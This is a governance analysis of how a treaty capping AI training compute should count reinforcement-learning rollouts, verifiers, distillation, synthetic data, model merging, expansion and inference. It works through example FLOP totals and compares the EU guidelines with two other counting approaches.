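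Purpose is hard to prove. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors must still show that the customer meant to evade the report. An AI developer's purpose would be harder to prove. People rarely have a good reason to make four deposits of $9,000, whereas developers train in stages all the time to check results, add new data or move to better chips. A vague ban might discourage them from improving a model even when they weren't trying to avoid the cap.

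The banking offence also has a different purpose, which is to protect the government's supply of information, and the deposits themselves are usually harmless. A cap is meant to prevent a model from existing, and a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is just as capable if its developer split the training for innocent reasons. A ban on splitting training to evade the cap should therefore only supplement automatic rules for adding up compute. States would also have to write the ban into their own criminal law, since the treaty itself would bind governments.

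### Training at many sites

Developers can also split a run across many small sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concluded that developers could evade existing and proposed compute limits this way, and that governments should respond with stronger rules for registering and tracking chips.

The definition of a run can address the legal side of splitting training across sites. If several sites train the same set of weights, their operations should count as one run, regardless of who owns the sites or which countries they are in. Article II of the draft treaty seems to allow that reading because it defines a run by what the computation does, not where it happens, but stating the rule explicitly would prevent disputes.

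Finding all the sites is a separate problem that no rule about adding up compute can solve. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the same principle to hardware, and would monitor every combination of chips that could together exceed the threshold. A lower cap would mean monitoring more small groups of chips.

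## Whether reinforcement-learning rollouts, reward models and verifiers count

After negotiators decide which runs to add together, they must still decide which operations within a run count. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where much of the computation doesn't update the model's weights. For the example model, the reinforcement-learning stage takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP is used to update the weights.

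### One step of reinforcement learning

In each step, the developer gives the model a batch of tasks, such as programming problems. The chips then do up to four kinds of work:

1. The model generates rollouts, usually several attempts at each task. With N active parameters, this costs about 2N FLOP per token.
2. A reward model or verifier scores the rollouts. If it is a model with V active parameters, reading them costs about 2V per token.
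3. A reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, also reads the rollouts. Developers use it to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. It costs another 2N per token, and some developers do without it.
4. The training program updates the weights, at about 6N for each token it trains on.

Only the update changes the model. Some methods also train a second model during the run, called a critic or value function, to predict how well a rollout will score.

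*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) puts the cost at 8N per rollout token, 2N to generate it and 6N to train on it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models to solve chess puzzles and also counted a forward pass through a reference model, which makes 10N. The 8N figure assumes that the developer trains on everything it generates. The developer of the example model generates five tokens for each one it trains on. If k stands for that ratio, the cost without a reference model is:

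**reinforcement-learning compute ≈ trained tokens × [6N + k × (2N + 2V)]**

For the example model, that comes to 4.2 × 10^12 FLOP per trained token, 3.5 times the cost of a token in pre-training.

If updates are the only reinforcement-learning compute that counts, the example model's total is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Including rollout generation raises it to 1.04 × 10^25, just above the cap, and including the verifier raises it to 1.14 × 10^25. If all of this counted, the developer would have to generate fewer than about 2.7 tokens for each token it trained on to comply.

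Developers have good reasons to generate more rollouts than they use. In the experiments in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), the model attempts each task eight times and learns from the differences between its attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, it learns nothing from the group. Reusing the openings of earlier attempts made such groups rarer, and for a model with 14 billion parameters, the average number of useful groups per step rose from 25.9 to 36.7. Counting discarded rollouts would encourage methods like this, because each one would use up part of the cap. If discarded rollouts didn't count, a developer could generate a hundred attempts at each task and train only on the best.

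Researchers report reinforcement-learning compute in different ways. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports only the compute for updates, including updates to the critic, and leaves out generation. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) counts generated tokens, including those in discarded groups. Negotiators who used published figures to choose a cap would have to check what each figure includes.

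### AlphaGo Zero

The most extreme known case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it. For each position, the system's neural network suggested moves, and a search program used the network to explore how the game might continue. The search produced better suggestions than the network had made alone, and the network then trained on them.

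At that ratio, generation for the example model's updates would take 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 65 times the cap. Language models currently need far less search per training token, but a rule that excluded generation would give developers a reason to use more.

Erben and colleagues would count AlphaGo Zero's self-play because a stronger or weaker network would have learned much less from the positions than the network that produced them did. This reason is less convincing for language models, whose answers are often useful to other models. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to help train V3. A better reason for counting rollouts is that the developer generated them to train this model, which remains true even if someone else could use them later.

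Developers can also shift compute between the parts of reinforcement learning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tested small models on fixed compute budgets and varied how much went to rollouts, updates and scoring. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the highest-reward runs used about 72% of the budget on updates when simple rules did the scoring, and about 44% when a reward model with 7 billion parameters did. A rule that counted only updates would therefore have recorded very different totals for runs that used about the same total compute. These were small experiments on mathematics problems, with only two attempts at each, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

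### What the existing rules would count

| Computation | Example model | EU guidelines | Joint Research Centre study | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the weights | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 10^24 | Seems to count | Counts, except perhaps unused rollouts | Counts |
| Running the verifier | 1 × 10^24 | Seems to count | Seems to count | Counts |
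| Running a reference model | Not used | Seems to count | Counts | Counts |
| Training a verifier beforehand | Not specified | Excluded | Excluded | Counts, unless the verifier is openly available |
| Training a critic during the run | Not used | Excluded | Seems to count | Counts |

The European Commission's general rule seems to cover running the verifier. The guidelines exempt purely diagnostic evaluation, but a verifier's scores determine what the model learns, so the exemption does not seem to apply even if checking answers counts as evaluation.

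Rollouts seem to count. The annex to the study by Erben and colleagues gives reinforcement-learning loops, in which the model's outputs determine its later training data, as an example of computation that counts. The way they treat preference training leaves some doubt, but the annex seems the better guide.

Casper and colleagues reject the argument that operations can be left out because the final model did not, in theory, need them. Discarded rollouts are an obvious example of such operations.

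### Training the reward model or verifier

The rules differ most over the compute used to train the scoring model. Epoch AI argues that this compute matters because the quality of the feedback determines what the model being trained learns. To build a reward model, a company may generate millions of answers and train on them. OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

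Leaving out a verifier's training does less harm under a cap than under a trigger threshold. A verifier is itself a model, so the cap limits its training, and running it counts toward the total of the model being trained. Replacing the example model's verifier with one that has 500 billion parameters would raise the compute for checking the same rollouts from 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could still use several specialized verifiers, each trained up to the cap, or a very large one trained before the treaty. A treaty could prevent the use of such an older verifier by counting the training of any verifier whose own total exceeds the cap.

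A critic is different because it learns from the model's rollouts and helps steer its updates. Erben and colleagues would count a helper's training in full when the two models improve each other during training, a condition critics seem to meet. The Commission explicitly excludes critics. A critic as large as the example model, trained on the same trillion tokens, would take another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting this compute is reasonable because the developer trains the critic for this run and the work is easy to attribute to one model.

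### How one developer counted its judges

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few published breakdowns of compute that separate scoring from the rest of reinforcement learning. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models by continuing to train open-weight Qwen models, and it reported the compute using the hardware method in the EU guidelines. For the larger model, language models acting as judges scored the rollouts on 32 dedicated chips, while the rest of the reinforcement learning ran on 208 other chips, later increased to 224.

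The developers counted the judges' chips as separate blocks of compute, 5.8 × 10^21 and 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP in the two stages. Together these made up about 6% of the 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP they reported for the larger model. The judges' share was about 10% for the smaller model, because the same number of judge chips ran alongside fewer training chips. The developers left out the compute used to train the judges, as the EU guidelines allow.

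These figures are imprecise. Chen and colleagues assumed that the judges' chips had the same utilization as the training chips, 35% in one stage and 56% in the other. If the judges' chips ran at 10%, they performed about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the reported amount. The uncertainty about the training chips is larger. In the second stage, their utilization was uncertain by 19 percentage points either way, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, almost twice the total attributed to the judges.

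The Thomson report shows that a developer can count the compute its judges use fairly easily if they run on separate chips. If the judges share chips with the model being trained, the developer also needs a record of how many tokens they process.

### How much compute now goes to reinforcement learning

These choices matter more when developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Recent figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. DeepSeek's figure for R1, roughly 20% in early 2025, covers all post-training. For Thomson's larger model, the reinforcement-learning stages and their judges made up 44% of the compute its developers used, not counting the training of the Qwen model they started from.

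Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the GPU-hours used to develop Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning took 17% of them, counting experiments but not synthetic data generation. For the final version of the largest reasoning model, 32B Think, it took about 8% of the GPU-hours, counting those for the base model.

At the other extreme, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. Digital Applied is a marketing firm summarizing Cursor's statement, and it gives no FLOP figures.

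Reinforcement learning's share of training compute is likely to grow. Epoch AI points out that R1-Zero, an experimental DeepSeek model, improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition using about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between the two. For the smallest model in this comparison, with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Chess puzzles are much simpler than the tasks that large language models face, so the trend is more informative than the exact numbers.

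Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on the counting rule. For the example model, it is 14% if only updates count, but 37% if rollouts and checking count as well.

For reinforcement learning, the number of tokens is a better starting point for estimating compute than the number of chip-hours. For Olmo 3 32B Think, generating rollouts took 68,500 GPU-hours and training on them took 27,400. Morrison and colleagues found that the training chips were idle about 75% of the time because they were waiting for rollouts. By the usual formula, training on the 18.7 billion tokens that these chips processed took only about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 4% of what they could have performed at peak speed. An inspector who assumed 40% utilization would get a figure for training compute about eleven times too high.

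### A verifier shared by many models

A company may use the same verifier for every model it trains. The compute used to run the verifier is easy to divide, because the company can record how many tokens the verifier processes for each model. If the verifier in the example processes 5 trillion tokens for the example model and 15 trillion for others, the example model's share is still 10^24 FLOP.

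There is no equally good way to allocate the compute used to train the verifier. If all of it counted toward every model's cap, a verifier trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would use up half the cap for each one. Dividing it among the models would be as easy to exploit as it is with a shared teacher. The EU's exclusion avoids both problems and seems a reasonable compromise for a verifier that is itself within the cap and no longer learning. It should not extend to a verifier that also writes corrected answers for the model to train on, because that verifier is acting as a teacher.

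### A verifier that is ordinary software

Many tasks don't need a model to check the output. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code. In the chess experiments, the software only had to check whether each move matched the puzzle's solution. Wilhelm and Kao treat the compute used by such rules as negligible.

That seems right even for fairly slow tests. If the example model's rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, about the same as for Olmo 3's reasoning models, there would be 500 million of them. If checking each one kept a processor core busy for a minute at 10^11 operations per second, the total would be 3 × 10^21 operations, or 0.03% of the cap. Much of this work would probably not involve floating-point numbers.

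A treaty could therefore exempt ordinary software, but it would have to define the term. Some chess engines contain neural networks, and a detailed physics simulation can use thousands of AI chips. A workable test would count a checking program if it contains trained weights or runs on the kind of chips the treaty monitors. Switching to exempt software would reduce the example developer's counted compute by 10^24 FLOP, but the rollouts would still put the model slightly over the cap.

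### Rollouts bought from another company

A developer could pay a contractor to generate rollouts with the developer's own model. The operations are the same as if the developer had performed them, and all three approaches in the table above seem to count them. If they did not, the developer of the example model could remove 2 × 10^24 FLOP from its total by hiring a contractor.

Rollouts are harder to classify when the seller generates them with its own model. Erben and colleagues would probably exclude them as reusable data, because the rollouts don't depend on the current state of the buyer's model. The EU guidelines count private synthetic data but don't specify who must have generated it. Casper and colleagues explicitly include purchases, and would let the buyer estimate the compute from its market price if the seller won't disclose it.

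A price gives only a rough estimate of compute. Suppose the developer bought $10 million of rollouts instead of generating its own, and the whole price went to chip time at $2 per hour. At the 5% to 20% utilization that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, the purchase would represent 9 × 10^23 to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Added to the 8.4 × 10^24 for weight updates, the lower figure would keep the model under the cap and the higher one would put it well over, before counting any compute used for checking. The seller's profit margin would add to the uncertainty.

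That might be acceptable for a disclosure law, but a cap needs something more exact. The treaty could require sellers to tell inspectors, in confidence, how many active parameters their models have and how many tokens the models generated, including any discarded before the sale. If a seller refused, the buyer would have to assume that the rollouts came from a very large model, so the buyer would have a strong reason to choose another seller.

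## How distillation, synthetic data and merging pass compute between models

A company that sells rollouts from its own model is selling some of what that model learned. Distillation also transfers what a model learned, but on a larger scale and often within one company. In the example, the teacher has 500 billion parameters and generates 4 trillion tokens. This takes 2 × 500 billion × 4 trillion, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, three quarters of which goes into text that the developer discards. Training the teacher on 3 trillion tokens takes another 6 × 500 billion × 3 trillion, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP used for the example model's own pre-training and reinforcement learning.

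### Why a student learns cheaply

Ordinary text shows a model only one next token at each point. A teacher model can supply its probabilities for all the possible next tokens, showing the student what other tokens would have made sense there. The teacher can also write out solutions to thousands of problems, with working, and the developer can train the student on only the correct ones, so the student doesn't have to find them by trial and error.

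Erben and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a mathematics test on which models used to need about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. With good synthetic data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. That is one narrow test, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones.

A teacher can also make reinforcement learning more efficient. The usual method gives each answer a single score, which gives little information about which steps were good. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a teacher read the student's successful answers and indicate which tokens it would have favored. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student raised its average score on mathematics tests from 46.3 to 59.0, and the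 method beat reinforcement learning alone. By the usual formulas, having the teacher read every answer would take about half as much compute as generating the answers and training on them. That figure would not include the compute used to train the teacher.

Plain imitation worked less well when the teacher and student came from different model families. The student soon stopped improving and sometimes got worse. But the new method also worked across families, so negotiators shouldn't rely on family differences to limit distillation.

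Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in these ways can reduce the compute needed for a given ability by up to ten times. They base this partly on student models that are up to ten times smaller than their teachers, but the difference in size doesn't show that the students are equally capable. They also cite a comparison of language models that found a 60% reduction. Even that would let a developer under a cap of 10^25 FLOP reach a level of ability that would otherwise take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

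Casper and colleagues call the resulting gap in narrow counting rules the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the compute that trained R1, one of its teachers.

### Teachers below the cap, above it and older than the treaty

The example model's teacher is below the cap. A single teacher like this is not very worrying, because the parties have agreed to allow models of its size. Several teachers together are more worrying. A developer could train ten specialists, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and biology, with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, and then train one student on all their outputs. Every model would be within the cap, but the student would have learned from teachers trained with a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

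A model trained with help from specialist teacher models can outperform one trained alone. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment with kickstarting, a form of reinforcement learning in which trained models guide a new one that can surpass them. With several specialist teachers, the student model matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and its final performance was 42% better. The experiment did not use large language models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to them.

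If the teacher is above the cap, distillation is a smaller loophole than it would be under a trigger threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold and never releases, selling only the student. This works if the law covers only models on the market. Under a cap on training, the developer breaks the treaty by training the teacher, even if it never releases the model.

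The treaty must still specify whether a student model is lawful when its teacher is not. If the student stays lawful, a developer that expects to be caught can delete the teacher and keep much of the benefit. Treating the student as unlawful too would remove the incentive to do this, but it would be harsh on a company that had bought the teacher's text in good faith.

Teachers trained before the treaty are the hardest case, because nobody broke a rule by making them. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models already appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. If a teacher's training counts in full, nobody can lawfully train a student on the output of Llama 3.1 405B. Otherwise, developers can keep training students on the output of models too large for anyone to lawfully make again. Any developer can use an old open-weight model, but the owner of an old closed model would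 have a teacher that no newcomer could lawfully match.

This advantage would probably fade. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a new model trained at the cap would match an old model trained with 10^26 FLOP after about two years. A ban on learning from old models would therefore matter most just after the treaty took effect, when developers would also find it hardest to check which of their data came from those models.

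### How the existing rules treat synthetic data

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used to train the teacher model. Erben and colleagues count neither if the data is reusable. Casper and colleagues count both unless the resources were already open. They say the Commission's earlier draft also counted teachers used in distillation, so the final guidelines are narrower.

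Suppose the example model always trains on the same 1 trillion synthetic tokens, but the developer obtains them in different ways. The rules seem to give these totals, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

| Source of the synthetic text | EU guidelines | Joint Research Centre study | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house teacher, text kept private | 1.54 | 1.14 | 2.44 |
| In-house teacher, text published | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2.44 |
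| Downloaded open teacher of the same size, text kept private | 1.54 | 1.14 | 1.54 |
| Text that someone else had already published | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The model would be equally capable in all four rows. Only the rule from Erben and colleagues gives it the same total each time, which is the consistency they wanted. But the rule does this by never counting the teacher, so it leaves the loophole open in every row.

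Erben and colleagues' rule is also less consistent when the teacher supplies probabilities instead of text. They list this kind of distillation among the processes that count, and would include the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it. If the teacher in the example only read the trillion selected tokens and gave its probabilities for each, running it would add 10^24 FLOP to the student's total. Writing 4 trillion tokens takes four times as much compute, but none of it is added to the student's total.

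The difference exists because the teacher's probabilities are supposed to be specific to the student. That is true when the teacher reads the student's own answers, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. But if the teacher reads a fixed text, the developer can store the probabilities and use them to train other students. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that distillation needs separate treatment.

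### Whether developers can trace synthetic data

Some in the industry object to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement. It argues that this compute has "no direct connection" to the data that ends up in a large pre-training run. Developers rarely include a whole synthetic dataset in the final mixture, and the submission calls it technically infeasible to isolate the compute behind the parts they do include.

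Developers discard very different amounts of generated text, which would be a strong objection to a rule that counted only the text a model trained on. Erben and colleagues point out that one developer might generate 10 answers to keep the best, and another 100, so the finished dataset is a poor guide to the compute used to produce it. But the Commission counts everything the teacher model generated, including the discarded answers. To calculate that compute, a developer needs the teacher's size and the number of tokens it generated, and can log both at the time.

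The objection is more convincing when several models draw on the same store of text. Suppose a second model uses a quarter of the trillion tokens that the example developer selected. It seems fair to charge it a quarter of the generation compute, or 10^24 FLOP:

**charge = compute used to generate the batch × (tokens used ÷ tokens selected)**

A developer could manipulate this formula by calling all 4 trillion tokens "selected" and then training on the best trillion, which would cut the example model's charge from 4 × 10^24 to 10^24 FLOP. Charging the whole batch to any model that uses part of it would prevent this. Developers could limit the charge to each model by generating text in smaller batches for particular models, with a separate log for each batch.

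### One teacher with ten students

Counting the compute used to generate text is fairly simple once the records exist. Counting the teacher's training compute is harder, because one teacher can have many students. Suppose ten students each take 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, excluding the compute used to generate their training text. The table gives each student's total with the example teacher and with a pre-treaty teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

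| Rule | Teacher of 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Teacher of 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the teacher | 5 × 10^24, lawful | 5 × 10^24, lawful |
| Charge it in full to every student | 1.4 × 10^25, unlawful | 4.5 × 10^25, unlawful |
| Divide it equally among the students | 5.9 × 10^24, lawful | 9 × 10^24, lawful |
| Bar teachers above the cap | 5 × 10^24, lawful | Unlawful at any size |
| Lower the cap tenfold for students | 5 × 10^24, unlawful | 5 × 10^24, unlawful |

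Dividing the teacher's compute among its students is the easiest rule to exploit. With only one student, the example teacher would bring that student's total to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding a second student, however trivial, would halve the first one's share of the teacher's compute and lower its total to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, within the cap. Dividing the compute by the amount of text each student trains on wouldn't help much, because training a model with 1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The rule would also make totals change retroactively, since the first student's share would depend on how many others the developer trained later.

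Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student prevents this. It also covers the ten specialists, whose training would all count toward their common student. But it prohibits some models that seem harmless. Companies often distill a large model into a small one that is cheaper to run. If the large model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the small one takes 2 × 10^24, the small one's total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the treaty would prohibit it even though it is weaker than the large model, which the treaty allows.

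The treaty could solve this by exempting the teacher's training if a student has only one teacher, that teacher is within the cap, and the student's own training takes less than, say, a tenth of the cap. A student trained with 10^24 FLOP might still surpass its teacher at some tasks, but the developer couldn't use the exemption to combine ten specialists. The 2 × 10^24 FLOP student above would still be unlawful, so negotiators would have to choose between a higher limit and a stricter rule.

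Barring the use of teacher models above the cap is simpler, because nobody has to calculate a share of the teacher's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a corresponding rule for trigger thresholds as one of two remedies. It would regulate every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold. New York's original RAISE Act had a similar clause for students of frontier models, but legislators removed it in 2026.

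A bar would have to avoid the gaps in the repealed clause. The New York State Senate defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". That definition excluded a student as large as its teacher, and a student that learned only some of the teacher's skills. The clause also covered only students of models that had passed the main threshold, so it did not cover a student's own students. Under a cap with that last gap, a developer could use a small intermediate model to pass on the old teacher's text. A bar should therefore cover any output of the larger model, however many models it has passed through.

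A ban on training with text written by models above 10^25 FLOP would need a minimum amount below which it didn't apply. The web already contains a great deal of such text, and nobody can remove all of it from a training set. The ban could cover only text that a developer knowingly generated, bought or selected because such a model had written it. Enforcement would then require evidence of what the developer knew, which is a weakness, but a ban without this limit would make almost every new model unlawful.

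Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest lowering the threshold for students by the amount of compute that distillation saves, up to a factor of ten. Under the example cap, students would have a limit of 10^24 FLOP. This avoids having to find out how the teacher was made, but it sets the same limit for every student, whether its teacher took 10^22 FLOP or 10^26. A model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary pre-training would be allowed, but adding one small synthetic dataset would make it count as a student and put it over the limit.

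### Merging ten models into one

When a developer merges models, the learning passes directly through the weights, so there is no text to trace. Suppose ten models each have a total of 10^25 FLOP, exactly at the cap. The merged model's total depends on the counting method and on whether the ten share any training. In the last column, all ten come from one base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and each was then trained separately with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

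| Method | Ten unrelated models | Ten versions of one base |
|---|---|---|
| Add every model's total | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Count the shared base once | 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Take the largest model only | 10^25 | 10^25 |

When ten models trained from the same base are merged, adding up their total compute counts the base ten times. This would penalize the routine practice of training a few parallel versions near the end of a run and averaging their weights. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce the combined weights but don't specify how to treat a shared base. A developer could reasonably count the base's compute only once.

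When a developer averages the weights of models that share a base, Erben and colleagues would count the base's compute once. When a developer assembles existing models into a mixture of experts, they would count only the largest model's compute. They compare this mixture to an ensemble, a group of separate models whose answers a program chooses between. They don't add up the compute of an ensemble's members either, because an ensemble mostly draws on abilities its members already have.

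Ten unrelated models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would therefore count as 10^26 FLOP if the developer averaged their weights, but as 10^25 if it installed them side by side as experts. This difference is hard to justify under a cap, particularly as averaging unrelated models may produce a worse model. Erben and colleagues apply another rule to models for different kinds of data, so if a developer joins separately trained text and image models, the training compute of both counts in full.

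Adding up the compute of every model in a merge can overstate what the developer has gained, as it can when the models are branches of one project. But counting only the largest would let a developer use far more compute than the cap allows. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, ten experts trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as only 9 × 10^24 in total, leaving 10^24 to train them to work together. The developer would report 10^25 FLOP for the finished model after using 9.1 × 10^25.

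Counting each distinct run once seems the best of the three methods for a cap. It would sometimes count too much compute for a merger that added little, but the developer could keep the original models and lose only the combined one. An ensemble could remain exempt until the developer trains its members together or puts their weights into one model, at which point their compute should be added together.

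### Reusing and expanding a trained model

Model expansion also passes on compute through the weights. The developer copies a small trained model's weights into part of a bigger network, then trains the whole network or only the new part. Pistillo and Villalobos show results in which expanded models needed about half the compute to match ordinary ones, and the small starting model had taken only 1% of the total.

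One way around a threshold is to keep the original training and the expansion each below the limit, even though together they exceed it. Counting the total compute across a model's lineage already prevents this.

Calculating that total needs some care if the developer trains only the new part. The old weights don't change, but they still take part in the forward pass, and the backward pass usually has to go through them as well. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each of these frozen weights instead of six:

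**compute = (2 × weights in training + 4 × all weights) × tokens**

Suppose a developer has used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model with 200 billion parameters. It then adds another 200 billion parameters and trains only the new ones on 1 trillion tokens. The expansion takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, just over the cap. A developer that counted only the new weights would report 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the expansion and a lawful total of 9.7 × 10^24.

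In the second way around the threshold, even the combined total stays below the limit, but the model is as capable as one that would normally exceed it. To account for this saving, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the limit for expanded models. They suggest reducing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^24 for these models, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. They also want to adjust the limit for reincarnation, in which a developer uses an earlier model to speed up reinforcement learning for a new one. They cite savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier model and 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

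Lowering a developer's limit for using these techniques is harder to defend than counting compute the developer left out. Once the starting model's training compute is counted, the remaining saving from expanding that model is an efficiency improvement, like a better network design or cleaner data. Developers would have no reason to report a technique if doing so halved their limit, and inspectors would have to estimate the saving separately for every new method. If efficiency improves enough to make the cap too permissive, the parties could lower it for everyone.

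## Whether inference and learning after release should count

A developer at the cap can't lawfully train its model further, but it can let the model work longer on each answer. This extra inference doesn't change the model's weights, so a rule about training doesn't count it. The developer may also want to keep training the model after release, and a rule written for finished models may not count this training either.

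### How inference can replace training

The simplest method is repeated sampling, in which the model attempts a problem several times and a checker picks out a correct attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Without a checker to identify a correct answer, the developer can take the most common one, but this helps much less. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) considers two tasks, one that a model usually gets right and one that it usually gets wrong. With many attempts, majority voting levels off at 50% correct across the two, while a perfect checker would bring the score close to 100%.

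A model can also write out longer reasoning or search through partial solutions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts these methods with training a stronger model, which takes a lot of compute up front but improves every later answer. Extra inference improves only the current answer, but the developer can save it for the questions that need it most.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that ten times as much inference often helps as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord's rule of thumb counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

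**effective training = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference**

By this rule, it takes about 27 times as much inference to match a tenfold increase in training. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference can replace about a hundredfold increase in training, after which the gains usually stop. The gains continue for longer in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times the inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training. Both papers rely mostly on experiments from 2021 to 2024, some of them on board games.

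More recent work suggests that developers would also train their models differently. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to 106 small models that included the number of attempts, k:

**loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ**

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. More parameters, more text and more attempts all lower the loss. But each attempt takes 2N operations per token, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same inference compute. The best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

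At 10^25 FLOP, the usual ratio of tokens to parameters gives a model with about 290 billion parameters, trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. With the same training compute, a model with 50 billion parameters could train on 33 trillion tokens, and it could make almost six attempts at a problem with the compute the larger model needs for one. Both models would be at the cap, even if the smaller one solved more problems. The models in the experiments all had fewer than a billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.

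Extra inference can also add a lot to a small model's performance. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that a model with 2.6 billion parameters, which passed each token through its layers four times, scored 26.7% on a 2026 mathematics competition, while a model with 4 billion parameters scored 3.3%. The smaller model used 2.63 times as much inference compute per token. The two started from different base models, so the extra inference may not explain the whole difference.

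Extra inference also has limits. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that accuracy rose with inference compute and then leveled off, sooner on easy tests than on hard ones. Extra inference did not solve problems beyond a model's basic reasoning ability, however much was used. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used a mathematical model to show that extra attempts beat extra training when the model scoring them is good and the task is easy, and that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) found that letting models reason before translating lowered a standard quality score by just over one percentage point.

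But developers keep raising the point at which the gains stop. Ord notes that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without reaching a plateau.

The substitution saves compute overall only if the developer wants few enough questions answered. A 10,000-token answer from the example model takes 4 × 10^15 FLOP. By Ord's rule, using 27 times as much compute on each answer would help as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, which for a model at the cap would take another 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The extra inference would stay below that amount for about the first 870 million answers. A company serving the public might pass that number quickly, but a laboratory with a few thousand hard problems, perhaps in weapons research, would not reach it.

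### Leaving inference outside the cap

The case for leaving inference out is that it serves users and doesn't change the model. Erben and colleagues also point out that training thresholds are aimed at developers, whereas companies further down the supply chain would use these inference techniques. Erben and colleagues would count the same techniques when a developer uses them in training, for example to generate rollouts.

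Ord adds that a model that depends on heavy inference is less dangerous in some ways. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Someone who stole the weights would still have to pay for that inference.

Existing rules leave inference out by default. In September 2026 Ansari compared the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the British code of practice, and found that none attaches a duty to inference. The California and New York laws also count only operations used for training.

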